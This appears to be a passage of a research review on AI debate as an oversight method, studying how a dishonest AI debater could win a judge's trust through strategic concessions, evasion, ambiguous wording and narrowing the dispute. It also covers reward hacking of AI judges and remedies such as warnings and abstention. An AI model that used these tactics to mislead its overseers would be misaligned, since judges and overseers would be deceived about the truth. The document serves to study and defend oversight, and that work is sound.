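- The honest debater mentions the key, and the dishonest debater doesn't respond to it.
- The dishonest debater grants that Marta had a key, and the honest debater doesn't mention it.

Comparing the first version with the third would show whether the concession helps the debater overall. Comparing the second with the third would show how much the debater gains from being the one to mention the key, since the judge learns about it in both. The researchers would then need to repeat the test with the honest debater conceding a point, such as the damage to the station roof. If judges reward both debaters equally for conceding, concessions may do little harm to the verdicts. The danger is greatest if the dishonest debater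 gains more, or if training teaches only that debater to concede.

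## Do judges give too much credit for true but minor points?

Some judges give too much credit for true but minor points. In the clearest case, an experiment let AI judges check a few of the debaters' claims. These judges chose the wrong answer more often than judges who could check nothing, partly because they would confirm an irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then believe that debater's conclusion. Strategic concessions rely on the same mistake, though these statements weren't concessions.

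### Checking a few facts can make a judge worse

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, with their governments, histories and unresolved problems. Each of the 106 debate questions had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy compared with its rival's.

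Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, debated each question for three rounds. Only the debaters could read the description of the continent. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each judge saw three debates per question, or 318 in all.

In some runs, the judge could also send queries to a fact-checker, another copy of the larger model that had the description. A query had to ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

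| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Smaller model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With two queries, the failure rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for both judges. The larger judge gave 30 wrong verdicts instead of 6. It made no mistakes with 20 queries, but it judged only 39 debates that way. Even at its failure rate with no queries, we would expect less than one mistake in 39 debates.

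The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two main causes.

The first was a bad answer from the fact-checker, which would reject a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater when a judge asked about it. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but not whether anyone had disputed the penalty, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". Errors like this explained about 60 percent of the larger judge's new mistakes.

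The second cause was misplaced credit. A judge would ask about a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, learn that it was true, and conclude that this debater had the better argument. This explained about 80 percent of the smaller judge's new mistakes. A better fact-checker wouldn't prevent them, because the statements were true.

Judges should give very little credit for a confirmed statement if honest and dishonest debaters both get most facts right. Suppose that 95 percent of an honest debater's factual statements are true and 90 percent of a dishonest debater's are. Confirming one statement then multiplies the odds that the speaker is honest by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. A judge who was 50 percent confident that the speaker was honest should move to about 51 percent, so a single irrelevant fact should almost never change the verdict.

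### How this differs from a concession

In the beacon debate, a judge making this mistake might ask whether the wind tore panels off the roof, learn that it did, and decide that the storm put out the beacon. The damaged roof seems to support the storm explanation, so the judge may be overrating it as evidence without trusting the debater any more than before.

A conceded fact supports the other side. If the dishonest debater concedes that Marta had a key, and the judge asks and learns that she did, this helps the debater only if the judge cares more about the debater's accuracy than about what the key suggests. The experiment doesn't show whether judges would reason that way. An experimenter could test this by comparing verdicts after the judge confirms a fact the dishonest debater conceded with verdicts after the judge confirms a fact the debater used in its own favor.

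The dishonest debaters also had no plan to exploit the queries. They argued as convincingly as they could, and the judges decided what to check. A debater that deliberately conceded minor points would give the judge statements that are easy to confirm, and the judge might use the few available queries on those.

Both judges are far weaker than current AI models. The larger one was less prone to misplaced credit than the smaller one, so more capable judges may make this mistake less often.

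### Mistakes by human judges

For the human debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the researchers recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. The researchers then looked for the causes of each wrong verdict, and could list more than one. These are the causes most relevant to misplaced credit:

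| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge relied on superficial behavior | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

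Based on the percentages, judges reached about 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. No category covers concessions, so if a judge trusted a debater for seeming fair-minded, the researchers would probably have recorded the cause as superficial behavior or as rhetoric and style. Those two causes account for at most five of the 24 wrong verdicts in debates, whereas missing evidence contributed to 11.

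A concession could still be more effective when the judge lacks important evidence. In over half of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge never obtained the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A consultant may find it easier to withhold such evidence after volunteering a harmless point.

In feedback sessions, the participants noticed a version of this tactic while discussing how a dishonest consultant should respond when the judge asks for evidence supporting the other answer. If the consultant says there is none, the judge may wonder why that answer was an option at all. The participants' notes therefore suggest that appearing compliant can help. In the beacon story, a consultant defending the storm could answer such a request by mentioning the key and the quarrel.

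The notes don't specify what a compliant consultant should reveal or how often this worked. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, but that figure covers many methods. The notes also warn judges not to believe debaters just for engaging with them, which suggests the participants considered this a real temptation.

In one of the published debates, a genuine quote supports a wrong answer until someone adds the missing context. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The dishonest debater argued that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them that his side favored any disturbance near the United States.

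At first the judge gave the wrong answer a 70 percent chance, partly because they had overlooked some of the honest debater's evidence. The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99 percent for the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant used the same line about a disturbance, and with no opponent to bring up the invoice, the judge got the answer wrong. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the benefits of debate, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

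### Motive, opportunity and physical evidence

Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates used four rhetorical devices: technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to the first information they receive. Across 369 human judges, the average shift towards the side using a device was 8.6 percentage points. Estimates for each device ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Jargon is the most similar to a strategic concession, since it can make a speaker seem credible without adding evidence.

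After giving their verdicts, 242 participants explained their reasoning. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity.

In the beacon story, the key is evidence of opportunity, the quarrel is evidence of motive, and the position of the switch is physical evidence. A dishonest debater who concedes the key and the quarrel therefore keeps the discussion on the kinds of evidence that were associated with worse verdicts. But the study used only four stories, and the physical evidence may have been especially clear in some of them, so directing a judge towards physical evidence wouldn't necessarily produce the same improvement.

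Liu and colleagues also asked participants which side seemed biased. The 88 who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical device voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Recognizing the device may have made people discount it. But the question came after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already voted against it.

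### Judges who verify and judges who summarize

A judge can work out whether a debater's claim is correct, or treat it as testimony and weigh it against what the other debater says. A judge who only weighs testimony has to rely more on how credible each debater seems, like the mock jurors who processed a trial superficially. Strategic concessions should therefore work better on such a judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found both approaches among AI judges. In their debates, one copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. In both versions, the judge could see the problem, so it could check for itself.

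The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones. A judge who approved everything would score badly. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts, or all of them for some models, to see how often the judge had verified the answer itself:

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Verified in consultancy | Verified in debate |
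|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate improved the verdicts of the first three judges, which almost always did their own checking. The other two showed only small differences, which could easily be due to chance. They checked less often once a critic was present, and tended to summarize the critic's disagreement instead of testing it.

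A judge who summarized the beacon debate might write that one side blames Marta, while the other blames the storm, concedes that Marta had a key and offers a verified quote. The concession makes the second side sound better in that summary. A judge who checked the evidence would ask whether the quote about the mast lights also applies to the beacon, and the debater's apparent fairness doesn't affect the answer.

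A failure to verify may not explain why debate didn't help the last two judges. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the judges had little to gain by listening. With only five pairs of models, Elasky and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The first result in the table depends partly on the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt reduced the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

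The experiment doesn't show how a judge who verifies would respond to a strategic concession, because neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong and the judge could see the whole problem. The beacon judge, by contrast, can check whether a quote supports a conclusion but can't look through the story for the switch.

The timing of a concession might also matter. For the three judges that debate helped, removing the later speeches left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Under those conditions, a concession in a later reply would rarely change the outcome.

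### Which kinds of credibility persuade AI judges?

AI judges may credit different things than human judges do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. One reply in each pair had won a delta, the forum's mark for a changed mind, and the other had not. Eight language models played the original poster and decided whether each reply would change their view. Their agreement with the real posters was only 0.08 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

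The models gave more weight than people did to appeals to credibility, at least when a reply combined them with other kinds of appeal:

| Kind of appeal in the reply | Persuaded the real poster | Persuaded the models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility only | 31% | 30% |
| Credibility and emotion | 43% | 49% |
| Credibility, emotion and logic | 57% | 66% |

"Credibility" here means personal experience, expertise or reference to an authority. Admitting a weakness is a different kind of appeal, and Chen and colleagues didn't label concessions. A judge could give too much weight to expertise without doing the same for admissions of weakness.

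Some of their other results suggest that AI judges are influenced less than people by how a speaker comes across. Confident words such as "certainly" made replies more persuasive to people but had no clear effect on the models. Words such as "we" and "our", which can build rapport, made the models less likely to accept a reply and had no clear effect on people. If these patterns carry over to debate, a debater facing an AI judge may gain little from sounding friendly and lose little by hedging.

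The models also favored replies that used more of the original poster's vocabulary, whereas people favored replies that used less of it. A concession usually repeats something the other person said, so it could make a reply slightly more persuasive to a model even if the model doesn't reward candor. It's uncertain whether this would happen in an AI debate, where the judge hasn't written an opening post.

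All eight models became harder to persuade when they predicted the original poster's reaction as outside observers. A debate judge is also an observer, so results from models playing the poster may overstate how easily an AI judge gives credit. But a debate judge has to decide what is true rather than predict whether someone else will change their mind.

### Do AI judges favor balanced answers?

Peer review is a closer parallel to strategic concession, because authors often disclose the limitations of their own work. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared the limitations disclosed in 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with the weaknesses that reviewers listed. Reviews by OpenAI's GPT-4o overlapped with the disclosed limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. Three other language models also repeated those limitations more than human reviewers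 did.

Ye and colleagues warn that authors could exploit this by disclosing trivial or easily fixed weaknesses, which an AI reviewer might then present as the paper's main problems. In the beacon debate, an AI judge could similarly treat the key and the quarrel as the main objections to the storm explanation because the dishonest debater mentioned them. This could happen even if the judge didn't trust the debater, since the concession would influence the judge's list of objections rather than its opinion of the debater.

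The study doesn't show whether disclosing a limitation helps authors, because it didn't measure how disclosure affects a paper's score. A reviewer who repeats a limitation may also mark the paper down for it. A direct test would give reviewers the same paper with and without a disclosed trivial limitation, then compare the scores and the number of serious flaws they found.

In *Argument Collapse*, three AI judging methods favored essays by language models over human essays with the same main argument in 89 to 96 percent of debates. The models' essays tended to hedge more, which could suggest that AI judges favor balance. But two of the methods also compared the main arguments alone and still favored the models' versions, in 63 and 87 percent of debates, a preference that concessions elsewhere in the essays can't explain.

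Length might also explain any apparent preference for concessions. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favor longer arguments even when they are worse. Adding a concession without cutting anything else makes a speech longer, so an experiment would need to compare that speech with an equally long one that concedes nothing.

AI judges also respond to persuasive wording in answers they could check. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI judges on solutions to mathematics problems. Persuasive language swayed all of them, and they often gave wrong solutions higher scores because of it.

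*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports on AI judges that assessed answers to questions about images. On average, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. If debate judges react similarly, a dishonest debater may gain little by adding a concession to an explanation that already sounds plausible.

The judge's vulnerability also depends on whether it hears from one side or two. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI judges assessing claims about Covid and climate change both became much less accurate when a single consultant argued for the wrong answer. Their accuracy was steadier when they heard two opposing debaters.

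## What can the opposing debater do about a strategic concession?

An opponent can make a strategic concession backfire, mainly by bringing up what the speaker left out. But speakers also have less to lose by conceding when they face an opponent, because they lose nothing by granting a point that the other side is about to prove.

### Points the opponent would prove anyway

Suppose the dishonest debater in the beacon story is deciding whether to admit that Marta had a key. If nobody else would mention the key, the fact alone lowers the judge's confidence in the storm from 50 to about 44 percent. If the honest debater is certain to quote the passage about the key, the judge's confidence will fall by that much anyway, so the admission doesn't lower it further. If there is a 75 percent chance that the honest debater will quote it, the admission lowers the judge's confidence by about one and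 a half points on average. A consultant has no opponent to quote the passage, so the same admission lowers the judge's confidence by the full six points or so, unless the judge happens to ask about the key.

Mock trials show a similar pattern. In the negligence case that Williams and colleagues used, a shipyard worker had died of lung cancer, and the expert on his side had once testified that the method he was now using was unscientific. Stanchi reports that the worker's side won the votes of 65 percent of jurors when the expert volunteered this fact, 43 percent when the opposing lawyer raised it, and 58 percent when nobody did. In the assault trial, jurors who learned of the defendant's earlier convictions from his own lawyer were more likely to think him guilty than jurors who never learned of them, so volunteering the convictions helped only because they would have come out anyway.

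A judge might give less credit for an admission that the opponent was about to force. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, tested this on 180 students who read short scenarios, some of which indicated that somebody else could have revealed the damaging fact. In the legal scenario, this made no significant difference to the speaker's credibility. But the students may have missed this detail. When Kotowski checked whether they had noticed it, its presence accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in their answers.

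### Using the granted point

The honest debater can build on the concession:

> My opponent accepts that Marta had a key to the beacon room. In the morning, the cook found the switch in that room set to "off", and the lamp lit as soon as he turned it back on. So the lamp went out because somebody with a key switched it off, not because of the wind.

The key meant little by itself, since all four crew members had one. Combined with the switch, it helps show that a person put out the beacon and that Marta could have done it. The honest debater also doesn't have to use words proving that she had a key. A debater looking for harmless points to concede therefore has to guess what its opponent will combine them with.

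Another reply is to show that the conceded point matters more than the speaker suggested. The dishonest debater said that Marta had quarrelled with the captain only about spare parts. The honest debater could answer:

> The captain's ship was bringing Marta's replacement, and Marta wanted to stay. My opponent told you about the quarrel but not about that.

The missing fact gives Marta a much better motive and shows that the dishonest debater's candor was selective. A quote from the story can confirm the fact, so the judge doesn't have to take the honest debater's word for it.

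There is some evidence that pointing out specific flaws helps. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors became better at telling strong scientific evidence from weak when cross-examination highlighted the flaws in the weak evidence. But this was partly because it made their deliberations more productive. A single judge has nobody to deliberate with, and some earlier experiments without deliberation found no benefit.

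Simply repeating what the other side has conceded may be a mistake. Stanchi describes an experiment by Rice and Leggett in which a family sued a carmaker after their son died when his car overturned. The carmaker's lawyer argued that the son had been drinking. He gave the same speech in every version, but jurors rated him as less honest and less persuasive if the family's lawyer had already brought up the drinking. The family's lawyer had also answered the point in advance, which may explain some of the difference. Still, an honest debater could make a similarly poor impression by presenting the key as a damning discovery after its opponent has granted it.

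### Telling the judge what the concession is for

The honest debater could also attack the tactic itself:

> My opponent has admitted two harmless facts so that you will trust it about the storm.

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, tested an accusation like this in a mock trial. In the case, as Stanchi describes it, two cars collided head-on and one of the drivers died. The surviving driver was tried for vehicular homicide. The prosecution argued that he had been speeding and had veered into the wrong lane, while the defense blamed the death on the time it took to get the victim to hospital. The damaging fact was that the defendant had been drinking before he drove.

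In the first experiment, mock jurors read a transcript in which the prosecutor got the defendant to admit the drinking, the defendant volunteered it, or it never came up. When he volunteered it, he either gave no explanation or added that he had felt able to drive. Jurors were most inclined to convict when the prosecutor brought out the drinking and least inclined when they never heard about it. Volunteering it significantly reduced convictions, compared with leaving it to the prosecutor, only when the defendant gave no explanation. Jurors found him more credible only when he gave the explanation, though the researchers thought it might have sounded self-serving.

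The second experiment kept the version without an explanation and varied the prosecutor's response:

- The prosecutor repeated that the defendant had been drinking.
- The prosecutor made no use of it.
- The prosecutor accused the defendant of trying to manipulate the jury by revealing it first.

The admission worked about equally well whether or not the prosecutor repeated the fact, which counts against the idea that it works by turning the prosecutor's evidence into old news. But when the prosecutor exposed the tactic, verdicts did not differ significantly from those in the version where the prosecutor had revealed the drinking. Dolnik and colleagues concluded that the tactic no longer worked, though this result doesn't prove that the benefit had vanished completely.

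They also asked jurors to rate the evidence, and jurors rated it as weaker and less damaging when the defendant had volunteered it. Sponsorship theory predicts that they would give it more weight. Dolnik and colleagues suggest that jurors expect each side to present evidence that helps its own case, so when a side volunteers a damaging fact, they resolve the surprise by deciding that the fact can't be so bad. However, the experiment can't show whether jurors reinterpreted the evidence before reaching a verdict or played it down afterward to justify one.

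If this explanation is right, a debater can gain more by conceding serious points than trivial ones, because trivial points do little damage to begin with. The dishonest debater might do best to mention the switch before its opponent does, since the judge may then assume there is an innocent explanation.

Williams and colleagues found that credibility explained the effect on verdicts, but Dolnik and colleagues later found no sign that it did. Kotowski argues that the later test was inadequate, partly because it may have combined trustworthiness and expertise in one score. In the legal scenario in Kotowski's own thesis, though, ratings of the two were so closely correlated (0.94) that Kotowski combined them too. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from trust, and so how much a debater gains by conceding a point that does no damage.

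### When the accusation is false

In the mock trial, the accusation pointed only to the fact that the defendant had spoken first. A defendant who confessed out of honesty would also have spoken first. The dishonest debater can therefore make the same accusation when the honest debater grants that the storm damaged the roof:

> My opponent has admitted the storm damage so that you will trust it about the switch.

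The accusation may even be partly true, since the honest debater also wants to win. If both debaters make it whenever the other concedes something, the judge can't use it to work out which of them is right. A judge who reacts as the mock jurors did would stop giving either debater credit for conceding. The honest debater would then have less reason to volunteer anything its opponent wasn't going to raise.

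Careful judges might even penalize the concession. Stanchi reports that attentive jurors were more likely to convict when the defense used stealing thunder, and that researchers have offered two explanations. Jurors who think something is biasing them may overcorrect, and people who feel manipulated may turn against whoever seems to be manipulating them. Either reaction could hurt an honest debater who only described the evidence fairly.

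*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a similar problem in court. Each party can hide evidence but can't forge it. The opponent can question a party to suggest that it is hiding something, and the questions sometimes make an honest party look deceitful. For any given evidence, allowing such questions doesn't change the overall rate of wrong decisions. It only shifts some errors from one side to the other, because the questioner chooses questions that raise just enough suspicion to win.

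The results get worse once the questioner realizes it no longer needs evidence. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the model, gives the example of a patient suing over a treatment that went wrong. Some patients have an old medical record that would show the harm wasn't the doctor's fault, and they keep it hidden. The defendant can search for the record or question the patient. Since questioning is enough to win, the defendant stops searching. The court realizes this and becomes more suspicious of every patient who produces no record. The defendant can then ask questions that make roughly nine out of ten patients with no record look as if they are hiding one. The rate of wrong decisions rises from about a fifth to about a third.

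In the beacon debate, an honest debater who could win just by calling the concession a trick would have less reason to look for the passage about the switch. The judge would then be comparing the two debaters' accusations, which would help the dishonest debater because it has no such passage to find.

Fluet and Lanzi find that fewer honest parties lose because of a false suspicion if there is a right of reply, where the accused party's own lawyer can question that party again. This also lets some deceitful parties escape, but it reduces wrong decisions overall for any given evidence. In the beacon debate, the accused debater could reply by asking its opponent what fact it is accused of leaving out. The honest debater can name the switch, while the dishonest debater may have nothing important to name.

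Debaters will learn whichever reply wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when a single language model was trained on mathematics problems to please an AI judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Encouragingly, training two opposing debaters could reduce this problem. But a misleading choice of concessions is harder for an opponent to pin down than a mathematical error.

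### Pinning down what is in dispute

*Writeup*, an early 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI, describes debates in which people stood in for expert AI systems. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

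Dishonest debaters often evaded questions by ignoring them or pretending not to understand them. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and then raised a different question. A concession can also help a debater avoid a question while sounding cooperative. If the honest debater asks whether the switch was on or off, the dishonest debater could reply that it has already accepted that Marta had a key, and ask why anyone would black out a beacon over spare parts.

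Dishonest debaters could also use vague wording to escape refutation, by making a claim that was true in one sense but supported their conclusion only in another, then switching between the two. In the beacon debate, "the mast lights" could mean the small lights on the mast or every light on it, including the beacon. The wind did put out the small lights, but that doesn't explain why the beacon went dark. If the honest debater points this out, its opponent can graciously concede that the passage is about the small lights, then keep arguing as if it covered the beacon.

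Barnes and colleagues tried to prevent this with a form of cross-examination. With AI debaters, experimenters can save a copy of a debater as it was just after an earlier speech, and the opponent can question that copy. The copy doesn't know how the debate went on, so it can't adjust its answer to suit. The honest debater could ask it whether "the mast lights" include the beacon:

- If it answers yes, the honest debater can show that the beacon was on a different circuit.
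- If it answers no, the quote says nothing about the beacon.
- If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

The same method could show how much a debater means to concede. For example, a debater who grants that Marta had a key may or may not also be granting that she could have entered the room alone that night. The researchers had to use human players to approximate the copies. They thought cross-examination looked promising in several examples, but they don't report how often it led judges to the right answer.

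Debaters also had to respond to each objection by granting or challenging it. A granted objection became part of the debater's own argument, so the debater could not concede a point and then ignore it. If a debater challenged an objection, the next round could be about that objection alone, and whoever won that round won the debate.

Under these rules, a debater may grant an objection even if it is wrong. If an honest debater would win 90 percent of the time after granting a false objection but only 80 percent after challenging it, granting it is the better strategy. The researchers told judges to assume that a granted objection was probably valid, but they were fairly sure this inference wasn't correct. How much judges should infer from a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends on what judges infer.

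Narrowing the dispute can also help the dishonest debater, who can concede every claim except the one the judge is least able to check. In the beacon story, it could accept the key, the quarrel and even the position of the switch, but insist that a surge from the storm tripped the switch. The debate would then be about whether such a switch can trip by itself, which the story may not mention. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tested, the dishonest side could choose which challenged objection to debate next, because the researchers wanted a demanding test. They also describe a dishonest debater using an argument so long or confusing that the honest debater knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake. If the dishonest debater concedes everything else, the verdict depends on that argument.

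### When both debaters concede

If both debaters grant a true point, the trust they gain can cancel out. In the earlier example, honest debaters concede 60 percent of the time and dishonest ones 30 percent. If the two debaters decide independently, the probability that both concede is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent, whichever of them is honest. The judge therefore can't infer from the two concessions which debater is honest, and should consider only the facts conceded.

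Those facts may favor the wrong side. The key favors Marta's guilt by 1.25 to 1, and the damage to the roof favors the storm by 1.5 to 1. If the honest debater grants the damage in return, the exchange leaves the judge at 1.2 to 1 for the storm. The honest debater can make up for this if it also has the switch, which might favor Marta's guilt by 20 to 1.

Refusing to concede could be worse, because if only the dishonest debater concedes, only that debater seems candid to the judge. With the same rates, when one debater concedes and the other doesn't, the one who conceded is 3.5 times as likely to be the honest debater as the dishonest one. The ratio is 2 if the judge considers the concession without regard to what the other debater did. An honest debater therefore has a reason to match its opponent's concessions, even worthless ones.

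There is also a little evidence that readers dislike arguments that grant nothing. Stanchi describes a study by James Stratman in which court clerks thought aloud while reading the briefs in an appeal. Lawyers on both sides had hardly qualified their arguments. The clerks found this unfair and rejected about 70 percent of the supporting cases as irrelevant or inapplicable. But Stanchi points out that this was only one appeal and the brief Stratman analyzed closely also made plain mistakes, so the clerks may have been reacting to those.

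The debater with the weaker case usually has more to grant. In the beacon story, the facts against the storm explanation include the key, the quarrel, Marta's replacement, the position of the switch and the lamp that lit when the cook turned it back on. The main facts against Marta's guilt are the damaged roof and the broken mast lights. If each debater grants two points, they look equally candid, but the honest debater has granted both main points against its case and the dishonest debater only two of five. The judge can't see that difference until the honest debater brings up the other three.

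## How can judges and debate formats discount a strategic concession?

Judges can learn to give debaters less credit for conceding a point, and debate designers can change the rules so that concessions earn less. Researchers have tried some of these remedies against other kinds of persuasion, but no published experiment appears to have tested any of them on concessions in AI debate. Honest debaters also concede true points, so a remedy that makes judges distrust every concession would hurt them too.

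### What the conceded point is worth

A judge could ask how much the conclusion would change if the conceded point were false, and limit the debater's credit accordingly. If Marta had never quarrelled with the captain, the case against her would be only slightly weaker, so a debater who concedes the quarrel has given up very little and deserves little credit.

This question overstates how much the dishonest debater concedes by admitting that Marta had a key. She needed one to switch off the beacon, so if she had none, the storm must have done it, and the judge's confidence in the storm would jump to 100 percent. But learning that she did have a key lowers that confidence only from 50 to 44 percent, because the judge should have expected the engineer to have one. The debater could even grant that Marta was at the station that night. That would also look like a large concession, since she would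 be innocent if it were false, but it would give nothing away because nobody doubted it.

The judge would do better to ask how much its view should change on learning that the conceded point is true. For the key, that is about six percentage points. The judge can then limit the credit for candor to the same amount, so the debater ends up no higher than 50 percent. Under this rule, no debater can gain overall from a concession, however cleverly it chooses the point.

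If an honest debater concedes the storm damage, the judge's confidence in it would fall from 50 to 40 percent and could then recover by up to ten points, so the concession need not hurt the debater much. However, if honest debaters concede more often than dishonest ones, the limit makes the judge ignore useful information. With the rates in the earlier example, 60 percent for honest debaters and 30 percent for dishonest ones, the judge should be 62 percent confident after the concession, but the limit would keep that confidence at 50.

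The judge also has to know how much a point matters, and someone who hasn't read the story may not realize that everybody had a key. Elasky and colleagues suggest auditing a debate system before relying on it, to find out whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks what the critic says. A similar audit could test whether adding an irrelevant concession to a debate changes the judge's verdict.

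### Warning the judge

The judge's instructions could include a warning like this:

> A debater may admit harmless points to win your trust. Admitting one point does not make its other claims true.

In the mock trial by Dolnik and colleagues, an early admission stopped helping the defendant once the prosecutor called it manipulation. A warning in the judge's instructions would apply to both debaters and would not come from someone trying to win.

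Kotowski's experiment varied whether readers were "aware", which meant only that they learned somebody else had the damaging information. In the legal scenario, a bicycle maker admitted using weaker pedals than before, and some students read that the lawyers on each side knew the other side had test results. Nobody told the students that the admission might be a tactic, so the experiment did not test such a warning.

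The students rated the company's persuasiveness between 42 and 49 out of 100 in every version, including the one that never mentioned the weak pedals. The damaging fact did no measurable harm, so admitting it early brought no benefit that awareness could have removed. The students may not have tried very hard. Each had a 25-page packet to work through, and Kotowski had to collect 33 of the 180 questionnaires again because so many answers were missing.

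Kotowski also varied whether the speaker answered the damaging fact. This significantly affected persuasiveness only in a scenario about dating, where speakers who answered it scored about 54 and those who didn't scored 62. Kotowski thought the answer sounded like an excuse.

There is better evidence on AI judges. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had models choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one to which the researchers had added invented citations and scholarly jargon. In one version, the instructions warned the judge about this bias. In another, the judge gave a verdict, reviewed it for bias and then decided again. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer:

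| Judge | No warning | Warning beforehand | Review afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Reviewing the verdict worked less well than the warning because the judge often recognized that a citation was fake and the claim was false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. Of the 106 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. A debate judge should therefore probably hear about strategic concessions before reading the speeches.

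Warnings did little harm elsewhere. Yin and colleagues tested seven biases on three judges, and the warning lowered the score in 7 of the 21 combinations, by at most 1.8 points.

But their test can't measure how much a warning harms honest speakers. The invented citations always accompanied the incorrect answer, so a judge who rejected every answer with a citation would have had a perfect score. Both sides make concessions, however, so a judge who overreacted to a warning about them would reject honest debaters as well. A fair test would have to include debates in which the honest side concedes.

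### Declining to decide

Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, proposes that judges choose an answer with high confidence only if a debater has given fully satisfactory reasons for it. A judge may think one debater was clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections, and still put the chances at 50–50. Bowman accepts that many debates will then end without a decision, as long as the decisions judges do make are right.

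This standard makes it hard to win on candor alone. Suppose the judge decides only when at least 90 percent confident. In the earlier example, conceding the key raised the judge's confidence in the dishonest debater from 50 to 62 percent, well short of 90. But the same concession would raise confidence from 85 percent to just over 90, so it could still matter when the judge is already close to the threshold.

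Judges also have to recognize when they have seen enough, because a judge who is too easily satisfied will accept arguments that don't meet a strict standard. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human judges who were at least 95 percent confident after a debate between people were right only 88 percent of the time.

AI judges often choose a side even when they are allowed not to. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 claims that the dataset labeled as having mixed evidence. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples of it, but the models still chose a side on 21 to 48 percent of the claims. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) likewise reports that an option to abstain had no effect when AI models refereed the moves in a wargame.

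A judge's stated confidence can't reliably replace that option. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research showing that strong models are bad at abstaining on unanswerable questions and report unreliable confidence.

Asking about the evidence separately from the verdict may help. When Xu asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was mixed, two of them correctly answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side. A debate judge could likewise answer "Has either side proved its case?" in one conversation and choose the winner in another.

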